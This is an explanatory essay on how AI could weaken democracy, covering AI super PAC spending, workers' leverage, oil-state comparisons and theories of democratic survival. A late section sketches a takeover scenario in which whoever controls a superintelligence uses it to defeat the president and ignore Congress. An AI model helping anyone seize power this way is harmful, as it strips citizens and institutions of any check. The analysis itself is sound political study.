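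Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over a congressional seat in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to the attack on Bores that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, NDTV Profit reports.

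In the general election, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won when NDTV Profit reported the results, with two races undecided. Of the 17 candidates Public First backed, 10 won. These figures are poor evidence of influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed people in safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in a close race in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

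These results had other causes besides AI money. Democrats did well across the country, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. When so many voters hold that view, a candidate may lose more votes by taking AI money than the money can win.

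Leading the Future may still get much of what it wants, because blocking a law takes less support than passing one. Supporters of AI regulation normally need 60 of 100 senators, a majority in the House of Representatives and a president who won't veto the bill, while opponents can block it with 41 senators. But politicians do not always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winning candidate for governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation.

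The industry's two networks also opposed each other, so voters heard both sides of the argument about safeguards. But technology money paid for much of both campaigns, and both networks favoured developing AI. People who wanted the country to build much less AI had no comparable funder, though the ballot measures gave some of them a way to win without one.

### What a strike costs

Workers once used strikes to win the vote. In April 1893, Belgian workers began a general strike after parliament rejected votes for all men. Within days, parliament granted all men the vote, although it gave extra votes to those with property or education. Carvalho follows a well-known economic theory that European elites extended the vote and built welfare states partly because unrest threatened their safety and stopped their factories.

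AI could make strikes much less damaging to the people they are meant to pressure. In a standard textbook formula, a country that normally produces 100 produces 100 × *p*ˢ during a strike, where *p* is the proportion of workers still working (0.1 if 90 per cent strike) and *s* is labour's share of income. The formula assumes that the amount of machinery stays fixed and that nobody is irreplaceable.

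| | Labour earns 60% of income | Labour earns 15% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Output during the strike | 25 | 71 |
| Output lost | 75 | 29 |
| Owners' income before the strike | 40 | 85 |
| Owners' income during the strike | 19 | 69 |
| Tax revenue before the strike, at 30% of output | 30 | 30 |
| Tax revenue during the strike | 7.5 | 21 |

During a strike, owners lose less than the value of the lost output because they stop paying the strikers. If labour's share of income fell from 60 to 15 per cent, the owners' loss would fall from about half their income to less than a fifth, and the government's from three-quarters of its revenue to 29 per cent. Workers in the automated economy would also earn less unless output had grown a great deal, so they would probably have less saved to live on during a strike.

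The formula is least reliable for workers who are hard to replace. A few thousand engineers who kept the power stations running could stop every data centre in the country, even in an economy where labour earned hardly anything. But they would be few enough to pay off, like the automated ruler's engineers discussed earlier. They might also use their leverage for themselves, so other workers could not count on their support.

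### Why the rich might stop paying for everybody else

Carvalho thinks workers could lose this leverage even if AI were cheap and its suppliers competed fiercely. Owners have so far needed other people's labour and skills, which gave them reasons to support public schools and hospitals. Capable AI and robots would remove that material interest. He doubts that sympathy would replace it, because owners would have less contact with other people than even feudal lords, who lived among their clerks, cooks and blacksmiths.

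The very rich might also stop trading with the rest of the economy. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. The family sells cars, spends the profits on food, clothes and servants, and pays tax at several points. Then it converts the factory to make robots, which grow food and cotton on the family's land and do the housework. The family no longer buys or sells much, so there is little income to tax. The government could tax the land and the factory instead, if it were still strong enough to collect.

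People might lose some of their leverage by choosing not to learn skills that AI already has. An earlier version of a program from the AI company Google DeepMind had only matched the median entrant in coding competitions. When the company released a version that could beat about 85 per cent of entrants, students had less reason to learn to code. If fewer people learn, Carvalho argues, the next generation will be easier to replace even if the program never improves. He does not estimate how large this effect might be.

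### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future with highly capable AI to states that already get much of their income from oil rather than from their people's work. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine think governments invest in people partly because they need them, whereas a government that sells oil can neglect its people and still get rich. They expect AI to tempt companies as well as governments to neglect people. They think this temptation would be stronger than with oil, because AI could also replace officials and soldiers and, unlike oil, would not run out.

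Political scientists disagree about whether oil holds back democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with other differences between countries. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, so it is more informative to ask whether a country becomes less democratic as its own oil income grows. They tested this with data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for this to happen. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that there were at most eight whose politics those resources might have harmed.

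Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that from 1940 to 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. With the threshold raised to $500 per person, the ratio was five to one. Andersen and Ross also objected to how Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 countries. Many of those countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had moved further and faster, so oil could still have held the others back.

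Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and rulers could use the income to lower taxes and reward supporters. The timing fits this explanation, although many other things changed in those years. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the research, Ross (2013) concludes that there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

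This supports only part of the comparison with AI. The studies mostly concern dictatorships that failed to become democracies, but people also worry that AI will make existing democracies decay. Drago and Laine cite research that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and it remained one. Its public fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person.

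Dictatorships with similar oil income also treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. One explanation is that Oman's ruler had faced a serious threat of revolt and spent money on his people to prevent another one. If so, AI surveillance and robot police might be more dangerous to the public than AI income, because they would remove the threat of revolt.

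### Wages and jobs so far

Workers have not lost their leverage yet. Labour's share of income in the American business sector was about 54 per cent in 2025, down from about 63 per cent in 2000 and the lowest since official records began in 1947. Most of the fall since 2000 came before 2012, ten years before ChatGPT was released. Carvalho blames part of the long decline on offshoring and weaker unions. At its average pace since 2000, the share would take more than a century to fall to the 15 per cent in the strike example. AI could speed up the decline a great deal, but it has not visibly done so.

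Employment data also show little displacement overall, consistent with the survey of executives. The Budget Lab at Yale University reported in October 2025 that the mix of jobs in the American economy had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet spread.

Young workers may be an exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of Americans. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring at technology companies may explain some of this, though the researchers tried to allow for such shocks.

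These figures do not rule out a much larger effect later, since AI has improved quickly and firms take years to reorganise. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. A shift from taxes on wages to taxes on a few AI companies would be an early sign that a government was becoming less dependent on its workers.

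### Competition, taxes and votes

Competition could stop AI companies from becoming so rich. If AI can give legal advice worth $1,000 at a cost of $20, a single supplier might charge $900. With several equally good suppliers, the price would fall towards $20 and the client would keep most of the benefit. Unlike an oil company, an AI company must also keep spending to match its rivals, so it can't live for long on what it already has. These are good reasons to worry less that a few owners will buy the government. But lawyers who lose their work to AI still lose their leverage, even if the AI service is cheap.

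Taxes could replace lost wages, and the necessary rate depends mostly on growth. Suppose labour's share falls from 60 per cent of an output of 100 to 15 per cent. If output stays the same, the government has to take 45 of the owners' 85, or 53 per cent, to restore workers' income. If AI doubles output to 200, workers earn 30 and owners 170, so a tax of 18 per cent would be enough. Sharing the gains would then be affordable, but getting owners to allow it would be harder. Carvalho warns that they could shift profits to tax havens, which would do the most harm to countries without their own AI companies.

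Public ownership is another way to share the gains, and Norway's oil fund shows it can work. In a dictatorship, though, public ownership would probably make things worse. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to help dictators stay in power only once their governments, rather than foreign companies, received the profits.

Taxes and public ownership depend on voters who can still control the government. Pensioners have that control even though they don't work, and the 2026 elections suggest that heavy spending can't easily overcome public opposition to its purpose. The outcome may also depend on how equal a country is when AI arrives. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that the United States of the 1950s, with its steep taxes and strong antitrust policy, would probably have contained the damage, whereas today's concentrated wealth will magnify it. He adds that AI might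 provoke a reaction against that concentration.

### How plutocratic and dictatorial rule turn into each other

Under plutocracy, wealthy people can lose to other wealthy people, because opponents of a policy can outspend its supporters, as Public First tried to do in New York. Nobody can overrule a dictator, however much they spend. This difference disappears if one person owns more than half the wealth, because that person would win every dispute, like a founder with most of a company's votes.

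Rule by the wealthy can also become dictatorship when they help a politician weaken the institutions that restrain him. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that technology companies and populist leaders have different reasons to dislike independent courts and regulators, but both gain when these are weaker. The companies are taking a risk, because a court that can fine them also stops a president from taking their property.

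Russia went from dictatorial towards plutocratic rule and back within about 15 years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a small group of businessmen acquired much of Russia's industry cheaply, and in 1996 several of them financed President Boris Yeltsin's re-election. Some also supported the rise of his successor, Vladimir Putin. In 2003 the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the richest man in Russia, who had been funding opposition parties. A state-owned firm ended up with most of his oil company.

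## The conditions under which democracies work

Khodorkovsky had billions of dollars, but no court, party or crowd in Russia could stop the government from taking his company. Democracies work when rulers who try something like this fail, or when rulers don't try because they expect to fail. Political scientists have several explanations of why this happens in some countries and not others. They based these explanations on a world where people did the work of government, so we should ask what would change in each if AI did that work.

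### Losing an election

Governments in democracies leave office after losing an election, even though they still command the army when officials count the votes. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that a losing party accepts defeat when it expects to gain more by waiting for the next election, which it might win, than by fighting.

Suppose a party values a term in government at 60 and a term in opposition at 30. It has just lost an election and looks five terms ahead. If it accepts the result and has an even chance of winning each of the next four elections, it can expect 30 + 4 × 45, or 210. If it succeeds in seizing power, it rules unopposed for all five terms, each worth 90, for a total of 450. If the attempt fails, it gets nothing, and making the attempt lowers its total by 15 either way. With a 40 per cent chance of success, an attempt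 is worth 0.4 × 450 − 15, or 165, so the party accepts defeat.

The party would fight if its chance of winning each later election fell below one in eight. That could happen if the new government controlled the software that registers voters, ranks the news and answers people's questions about politics. The party would also fight if its chance of seizing power rose above 50 per cent, even if later elections would be fair. The obvious danger is a president who has lost but stays in office for another two months. Today he needs help from officers and officials, who know he will soon leave office. But AI systems that took orders from whoever held the office would carry out his orders until his last day.

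AI could also make defeat easier to accept. A losing party with its own AI could check every polling station's published result overnight against its observers' photographs of the paper results, which would once have taken thousands of volunteers. If the figures matched, the party would have less reason to think that the other side had cheated and would cheat again. This check isn't possible when voting produces no paper results, as with online voting in Moscow.

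### Why rich democracies last

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, counted how often democracies fell in 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990. They measured income per person in 1985 dollars, adjusted for local prices.

| Income per person | Years of democracy observed | Democracies that fell | Chance of falling in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
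| $2,001–4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% |
| $4,001–6,000 | 220 | 3 | 1.4% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

At the lowest incomes, the expected life of a democracy was eight years. No democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina in 1975, where income per person was $6,055. Economic crises were dangerous mainly to poor democracies. Across all income levels, democracies fell at a rate of 5.2 per cent a year when incomes had just declined and 1.6 per cent when they had grown, but above $7,000 per person none fell, even in the 107 country-years without growth.

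Przeworski and Limongi suggest an explanation that builds on the choice between complying and fighting. People who are already comfortable gain less from taking everybody else's income, and a rich country needs longer to replace what a war destroys. The first point holds only if extra money loses its appeal quickly as people get richer. If doubling one's income is as attractive at $20,000 as at $1,000, dictatorship is as tempting in a rich country as in a poor one.

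Other researchers dispute how much income matters. When Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007) allowed for lasting differences between countries in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, the link between income and democracy disappeared. *Democracy, Development and the International System* uses data going back to the early nineteenth century and finds that income does matter, though less after 1945. *Level of Development and Democracy* finds that in Latin America, democracies survived in some poor countries and faltered in some moderately rich ones.

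If wealth protects democracy, AI could help by making countries richer. But Przeworski and Limongi excluded six countries that got at least half their income from oil, the countries that most resemble an economy where AI does the work. They also measured average income. If AI doubled a country's output while most people's wages fell, average income would rise sharply even though the majority were living through a crisis.

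Wealth might also stabilise whichever kind of rule a country has when it becomes rich. Dictatorships became less stable as incomes rose to about $6,000 per person, but above that level they seemed to become more stable again. Singapore, with an income of $11,698 per person, was still a dictatorship by Przeworski and Limongi's definition in 1990. Their evidence above $6,000 is thin, because it covers only 62 years of dictatorship.

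### The threat of revolt

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why rulers would ever agree to democracy. Carvalho's account of how Europeans won the vote is based on their theory. In their basic model, the rich rule and everybody else can revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's income, and the rebels share what is left.

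If the rich get 40 of a country's income of 100, everyone else gets 60. A revolt that destroyed 25 would leave the rebels 75 to share, so they would gain from it, but one that destroyed 50 would leave them only 50, so they would lose. In general, if the rich receive a share *θ* of income and a revolt destroys a share *μ*, the rebels would get 1 − *μ* instead of 1 − *θ*, so they gain from revolting when *θ* is greater than *μ*.

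The rich could offer money to prevent a revolt, but the offer is hard to believe because nothing would make the rich pay again next year, once the crowd has gone home. Giving people the vote solves this problem because they can then set taxes themselves, even in years when nobody is protesting. The rich would still rather use force if it costs them less than the taxes would. For example, if voters would tax them by 30, the rich would concede the vote if putting down the revolt cost 40, but not if robots could do it for 5.

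AI could raise both *θ* and *μ*. If labour's share of income fell to 15 per cent, as in the earlier example of a strike, the rich would have the other 85. People would then have much more reason to revolt, since they would gain from a successful revolt unless it destroyed more than 85 per cent of income. But a revolt might also leave less to share, because the owners could lock or wipe the software that runs the factories as they left. It might even fail. If robot police cut its chance of success to 5 per cent, and success would leave the rebels 75 per cent of income, they could expect 3.75 per cent on average. That is much less than the 15 per cent they already have, and the same to them as a revolt certain to succeed that destroyed about 96 per cent of the country's income.

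The order of events therefore matters. If the owners' share rises years before anyone has reliable robot police, the public will for a while have both the motive and the means to demand lasting concessions, but it won't if the police come first. The model also gives a reason to doubt promises that AI companies will pay everyone an income once work disappears. People could not enforce even a sincere promise if they had lost their leverage by then.

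### Citizens who defend one another

Acemoglu and Robinson's model treats everybody outside the elite as a single decision-maker. Real citizens decide separately, and a ruler can exploit this by wronging only some of them. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, therefore models the defence of rights as a coordination problem.

In a version with invented payoffs, a ruler governs two regions, a north and a south. While he respects both, he gets 4 and each region gets 8. Then he seizes 4 from the north, keeps 3 and gives 1 to the south. A region that resists loses 1. Resistance works only if both regions resist, in which case the ruler falls and the north recovers everything he took. The table lists the payoffs in the order ruler, north, south.

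| | South resists | South stays out |
|---|---|---|
| North resists | 0, 7, 7 | 7, 3, 9 |
| North stays out | 7, 4, 8 | 7, 4, 9 |

The south does better by staying out, whatever the north does. The north knows this, so it doesn't resist alone, and the ruler keeps his 7.

The south may do better by resisting if the ruler could wrong it next. Suppose each region helps only a neighbour that has helped it. If the south stays out now, the ruler can wrong the two regions in alternate years, and the south will get 9 one year and 4 the next, or 6.5 on average. If both regions reliably resist, no ruler dares to wrong either, and the south gets 8 every year. Resisting leaves the south 2 worse off now but an average of 1.5 better off in each later year, so it is worthwhile if the south looks at least two years ahead.

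The two regions also have to agree on what counts as a wrong. A constitution can help by setting limits clear enough that everyone can see when the ruler breaks them. Weingast applies his model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Tories had supported the crown while it persecuted their rivals, the Whigs, but when James II threatened the Tories' own positions, leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The settlement of 1689 then listed things that no monarch was allowed to do. In Weingast's view, such limits last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them, which they will if they expect people to resist together.

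Laboratory versions of this game suggest that citizens need to communicate with each other to resist together. *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2014) found that playing the game repeatedly was far from enough to deter leaders from taking their subordinates' earnings, and that communication between the subordinates was critical. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when subordinates could write freely instead of sending restricted messages. Participants in a laboratory don't risk prison, so the percentages are a poor guide to real protests. More worrying for people who organise online, leaders in an earlier experiment with the same game who could read the subordinates' messages used them to choose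 whom to target.

AI could help a ruler hide what he is doing. The bank customers in Henan found one another quickly because they could all see what they had in common. Suppose the director of the housing office is more careful. His software mistakenly refuses 5 per cent of valid claims, and he raises that rate to 15 per cent for people who have criticised the government. Each refusal letter gives a different, plausible reason. A critic who is refused can't tell whether she has been punished or was unlucky, and her neighbours have no reason to defend her.

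The same technology could expose him. If 400 critics had an AI system compare their letters, it would find about 60 refusals where ordinary error would have produced 20, a gap that chance would almost never cause. The critics could then show this evidence to people who had not been refused. Weingast's south needs such evidence before it can decide to help.

AI could also reduce the risk of acting first. A thousand tenants might each be willing to withhold rent if the others did, but none wants to do it alone. Software can keep their pledges secret and release them once there are a thousand. This would backfire if the landlord could read the pledges early. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect advanced AI to make binding agreements like this much easier, but warn that it could also help someone organise a coup.

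### When rulers had to ask

David Stasavage argues in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) that government by consent arose where rulers were weak. Long before modern elections, many societies governed themselves through councils, usually where the ruler knew little about what people produced and had few officials to tax it. Medieval European kings called assemblies when they wanted taxes, whereas Chinese emperors had less need to because their bureaucracy could survey and tax land.

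Suppose a king doesn't know whether a village has harvested 100 sacks of grain or 40. If he always demands 30, he ruins the village in bad years, and if he always demands 10, he loses income in good ones. The villagers know the size of the harvest, so their spokesmen can offer him that information in exchange for a say in how he spends the tax. A ruler with satellite images and a record of every payment can estimate the harvest without them, so he has no reason to agree to this exchange.

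On this account, digital records and AI officials would remove both reasons rulers needed their subjects' consent. But modern democracies have had tax offices and censuses for a century or more. Stasavage explains this by the order in which institutions developed. Where assemblies were already strong, people could build a bureaucracy under their control, whereas a ruler who had the bureaucracy first did not need an assembly. This resembles the contrast between Norway, which was a stable democracy when it found oil, and oil producers that were not. Stasavage's explanation suggests that AI administration is a smaller threat to an old democracy than to a country that is still becoming democratic.

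*The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) shows how a ruler's dependence on officials can make legal limits hold even when nobody above him can enforce them. An official who carries out an illegal order may be punished when the ruler loses power. If she gains 10 by obeying but would lose 50 after the ruler's fall, she should refuse once she thinks his chance of falling exceeds 20 per cent. Her decision also depends on what she expects other officials to do, so a law can change how they all behave by leading each of them to expect the others to refuse.

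AI could weaken this restraint even in offices that still employ people. Suppose the official works in the tax office and the president automates only his police, which reduces his chance of losing power from 30 to 5 per cent. Her expected penalty falls from 15 to 2.5. This is less than the 10 she gets for obeying, so she now has good reason to do as she is told.

### The narrow corridor

In a later book, *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society. They call the state Leviathan, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for it. A state that overpowers society is a despotic Leviathan. Where the state is too weak to keep order or provide services, the Leviathan is absent, and people are at the mercy of whoever is strongest locally. Free countries are in the corridor between the two, and they stay there only if the state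 and society grow stronger together, each checking the other.

Bullock and colleagues apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs as well as highly skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

Among the despotic risks, Bullock and colleagues worry about control passing to very few people and about enforcement that is too perfect. In 2022 an American safety regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it. The law forbids it, but police officers are free to ignore harmless cases. Once software recorded every rolling stop, the regulator enforced the rule in full. Many laws depend on similar leniency, and a government able to punish every breach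 would have a pretext for acting against almost anybody. Bullock and colleagues think strict enforcement might also do some good by embarrassing legislators into repealing bad laws.

Private organisations could instead adopt AI faster than the state does. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) imagines this happening while the American government hardly adapts. It starts from the real example of New York, where taxis went from about 90 per cent of trips to about 10 per cent in five years as people switched to apps such as Uber, and the companies' ratings took over much of the work of a public taxi commission. In the scenario, the same thing happens to one public service after another. Neighbourhoods buy their own drones and face-recognition cameras, tax audits collapse because AI accountants make everyone's affairs too complicated, and by the 2040s some cities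 have become company towns with checkpoints. The essay describes this as informed speculation.

The corridor is a useful picture, but it is hard to test. There is no agreed measure of a society's power, so people can easily treat a country's loss of liberty as proof that it left the corridor. The picture also groups together everyone outside the state. A company that runs a town and the town's residents are both part of "society", yet the residents may have no more control over the company than they had over the government. AI could strengthen both the state and a few companies, and leave ordinary people with less power over either.

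### Parties, courts and associations

People usually limit a ruler's power through parties, courts and associations such as unions, churches and clubs, rather than as individuals. Many scholars think that democracies last where these institutions are strong.

Strong parties make electoral defeat easier to accept. Daniel Ziblatt's *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017) compares British and German conservatives as most men were getting the vote. The British party could accept democracy because it had built a large organisation that could win working-class votes. The German conservatives, who had no such organisation, relied on unequal voting rules and friendly officials, and many never accepted democracy when it came.

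Parties need members partly to knock on doors. If AI can talk to every voter by phone, a candidate needs money for software instead of 5,000 volunteers. The volunteers would have expected some say over the party's policies, and many would have quit if the candidate had begun to talk like a tyrant. A party without them might campaign just as well, but its leader would answer to fewer people.

Associations face a similar problem. AI would let a tenants' group with no paid staff read every planning document the city publishes and object to the relevant passages, which only developers can afford to do now. But associations also get their influence from their members' visible effort. A legislator who receives 10,000 letters can no longer tell whether 10,000 people care or one person used AI to write them all. In a scenario from the Foundation for American Innovation, AI lobbyists call members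 of Congress in the accents of the members' own districts.

Courts have no troops, so their rulings take effect only if other people act on them. A governing party can help enforce a ruling by telling its president to obey the judges, and a union can help by threatening to strike if he refuses. AI could bring justice to people who can't afford a lawyer, but it could also swamp the courts with cases. In that scenario, the extra cases push most commercial disputes to private arbitrators that use AI.

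Strong associations do not always help democracy. The political scientist Sheri Berman pointed out in 1997 that Germans joined clubs enthusiastically between the world wars, and that the Nazis recruited through those clubs. The number of members matters, but so do their goals and whom they are willing to work with.

### AI proxies for voters

Some researchers hope AI could give citizens more say. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models that could each represent an individual citizen's views on far more questions than anyone has time to study. They think a citizen could reasonably use her twin as a proxy when she lacked the time or knowledge to decide for herself, if it matched her interests in 99 per cent of cases.

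Even 99 per cent accuracy may not be enough. With 50 million voters, twins that were wrong 1 per cent of the time would cast 500,000 wrong votes. Random errors would nearly cancel out, but twins built on the same model may err in the same direction. That could shift the margin by as much as a million votes, or two percentage points, which is more than the winning margin in many elections. Whoever controlled the model could also cause such an error on purpose, and nobody would find it by questioning a single twin.

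Bullock and colleagues also raise a concern about dignity, because people who leave politics to a proxy may lose the chance to take part in a shared undertaking. Citizens who haven't argued about politics for years may also be slow to notice when a ruler oversteps his authority, and slow to trust the neighbours whose help they would need to resist him.

A more modest example already exists on the social network X, where users can attach corrections to misleading posts. The software favours a correction when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and anyone can inspect the code. Bullock and colleagues consider this a success, but the company's owner could switch the system off, much as Facebook ended its users' votes.

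### Where the accounts conflict

These explanations give different forecasts for the same country. If AI makes a democracy twice as rich and leaves most of its people without work, Przeworski and Limongi's figures suggest that the democracy becomes safer. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that it is in danger, because the rich have more to lose from taxes and may have less to fear from a revolt.

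They also disagree about the state. In Stasavage's history, a strong bureaucracy is bad for early democracy, but a country can't enter the narrow corridor without one. Both claims can be true if what matters is whether citizens were organised before the bureaucracy grew. Governments are now adopting AI much faster than they once built bureaucracies, which leaves citizens less time to organise.

Przeworski and Limongi doubt that economic development causes democracy. Some dictatorships ended for other reasons, as Argentina's did in 1983 after its defeat in the Falklands and Spain's did after Franco died. Boix and Stokes (2003) challenged their scepticism about development. The dispute bears on Kulveit and colleagues' idea that Taiwan became a democracy partly because it needed educated workers. Przeworski and Limongi calculate that if Taiwan's dictatorship had faced a 2 per cent chance of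 falling each year for reasons unrelated to development, it would have had about an even chance of being gone by 1995. They think geopolitics was the more likely cause.

More research on the past would settle some of these disputes, but not the most important one, which is what has protected democracy in rich countries. Average incomes, education and the government's need for its citizens' labour have all been high together there, so nobody can tell from these countries which of the three was responsible. AI would separate them for the first time. People losing their jobs to AI would endanger democracy if the government's need for workers was what protected it, but not if wealth was.

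The record of rich democracies is also too short to rule out a substantial risk of collapse. Democracies with incomes above $6,055 per person went 736 years without a collapse, counting each country's years separately. Even if each year were an independent test, that record would be compatible with a risk of about 0.4 per cent a year for each country, or about one in three over a century. The years are not independent, since many of these countries were allies facing the same events, so the real uncertainty is larger. Przeworski and Limongi also counted every country as either a democracy or a dictatorship, which would miss a leader such as Viktor Orbán, who kept holding elections in Hungary while he brought courts and much of the press under his influence.

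### Whether superintelligence would end democracy by default

Some writers on AI safety go much further and argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would by default end liberal democracy, even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted and a democracy built it first. They reason that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single person can do too much damage. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat everyone else combined, which would end that balance.

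Suppose the head of a military research agency controls the first such system and decides to keep it. If the president sends soldiers to seize the data centres, the system helps him defeat them. If Congress orders him to hand over the system, he refuses, and Congress has even fewer ways to make him comply than the president had. None of the conditions in this section would restrain him, because he needs neither votes nor officials and does not fear a revolt. Democracy might continue, but only as long as he allowed it.

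The usual reply is that this assumes one person or group gains decisive control before anybody else can respond. Rivals may be only slightly behind, and governments, courts and other companies would intervene. A messy contest that preserves some democratic institutions would then be more likely than a sudden dictatorship.

The disagreement is largely about timing. Suppose the leader needs nine months to turn a better AI system into the ability to defeat an army, and the nearest rival is four months behind. The rival will have a comparable system five months before the leader is ready, and can use it to defend itself. But if AI speeds up its own development so much that the leader needs only two months, the rival will be too late. Nobody knows how long the leader would take. Having to obtain computing power, electricity and factories would slow the leader down, because even a very intelligent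 system needs equipment to fight. People who claim that democracy would end "by default" assume that the short period is the normal case, but they haven't shown that it is.

However, rivalry between powerful groups can prevent dictatorship without helping citizens, as when medieval barons restrained their kings for centuries without giving peasants a vote. If five companies and two governments hold each other in check, their rivalry helps citizens only if some of them still need the public's votes, work or consent.

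Supporters of the claim accept two ways out. One is for AI to develop slowly and for many people to have it, so that nobody gets far ahead. This would be difficult because the best systems need enormous computing power, and wide access would also give criminals dangerous abilities. The other is to build AI that refuses any order to take away people's liberties, and to let outsiders inspect how its developers trained it. A law could require this, but it would have to take effect before anyone controlled an AI powerful enough to let them ignore the law.

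## Misaligned leaders and how checks and balances restrain them

Voters give a leader control of the police, the treasury and the army, and can't see most of what he does with them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. An agent acts for someone else, the principal, but has his own aims and knows more than the principal about what he is doing. A landlord has the same problem with a letting agent, but voters have less recourse than a landlord because the leader controls the police they would turn to for help.

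Voters can choose a misaligned leader, or leave a leader unaccountable by failing to restrain them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that a group keeps control only if those who act for it have goals close enough to its own, and if it can notice problems and intervene. Choosing leaders well helps keep their goals close to the voters' goals, and checks and balances help voters notice problems and intervene.

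### Keeping dangerous people out of office

*Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, focuses on who gets power. Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent if they score high on psychological traits such as narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Such people are rare, but they tend to want power more than others do and have fewer scruples about how they get it, so they are probably more common among rulers than in the general population.

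Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests for malevolent traits that a clever candidate couldn't cheat. No such test exists yet, and whoever ran one could abuse it. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with a form of schizophrenia that most doctors elsewhere did not recognise. A government with an official test for malevolence could similarly use it to bar its opponents from office.

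Even a good test would leave a lot of risk. If each new leader has a 5 per cent chance of being malevolent, a country has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one malevolent leader among its next ten. A test that caught half of the malevolent ones would reduce this to 22 per cent. It would not screen out ordinary misaligned leaders, who may be no crueller than anyone else but want to stay in office or enrich their friends.

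### When abuse pays

The economist Robert Barro in 1973 and the political scientist John Ferejohn in 1986 assumed that politicians act in their own interest. Voters can't write a contract that covers everything a leader might do, but they can dismiss him, so he weighs what he would gain from abusing power against what he would lose if dismissed.

Let *G* be the extra gain from the abuse, *p* the probability that it costs him his office, and *V* the value to him of staying in office. Because that value lies in the future, he multiplies it by a discount factor *δ*, which is less than 1. In its simplest form, the condition is that abuse pays when

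*G* > *p* × *δV*

Suppose a leader could gain 40 by steering public contracts to his family, and staying in office is worth 100 to him after discounting. If doing so has a 60 per cent chance of ending his career, his expected loss is 60, so he leaves the contracts alone. If the chance is 30 per cent, his expected loss is only 30, so he goes ahead. At 40 per cent he is indifferent, because the expected loss equals the gain.

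He can lower his risk of removal without interfering with the election. Suppose journalists have a 90 per cent chance of discovering the contracts, and voters who hear about them have a two-thirds chance of removing him, which gives the 60 per cent risk of removal. If his friends buy the main television stations and the chance of discovery falls to 45 per cent, his risk of removal falls to 30 per cent, even though voters who hear about the contracts are as willing to remove him as before.

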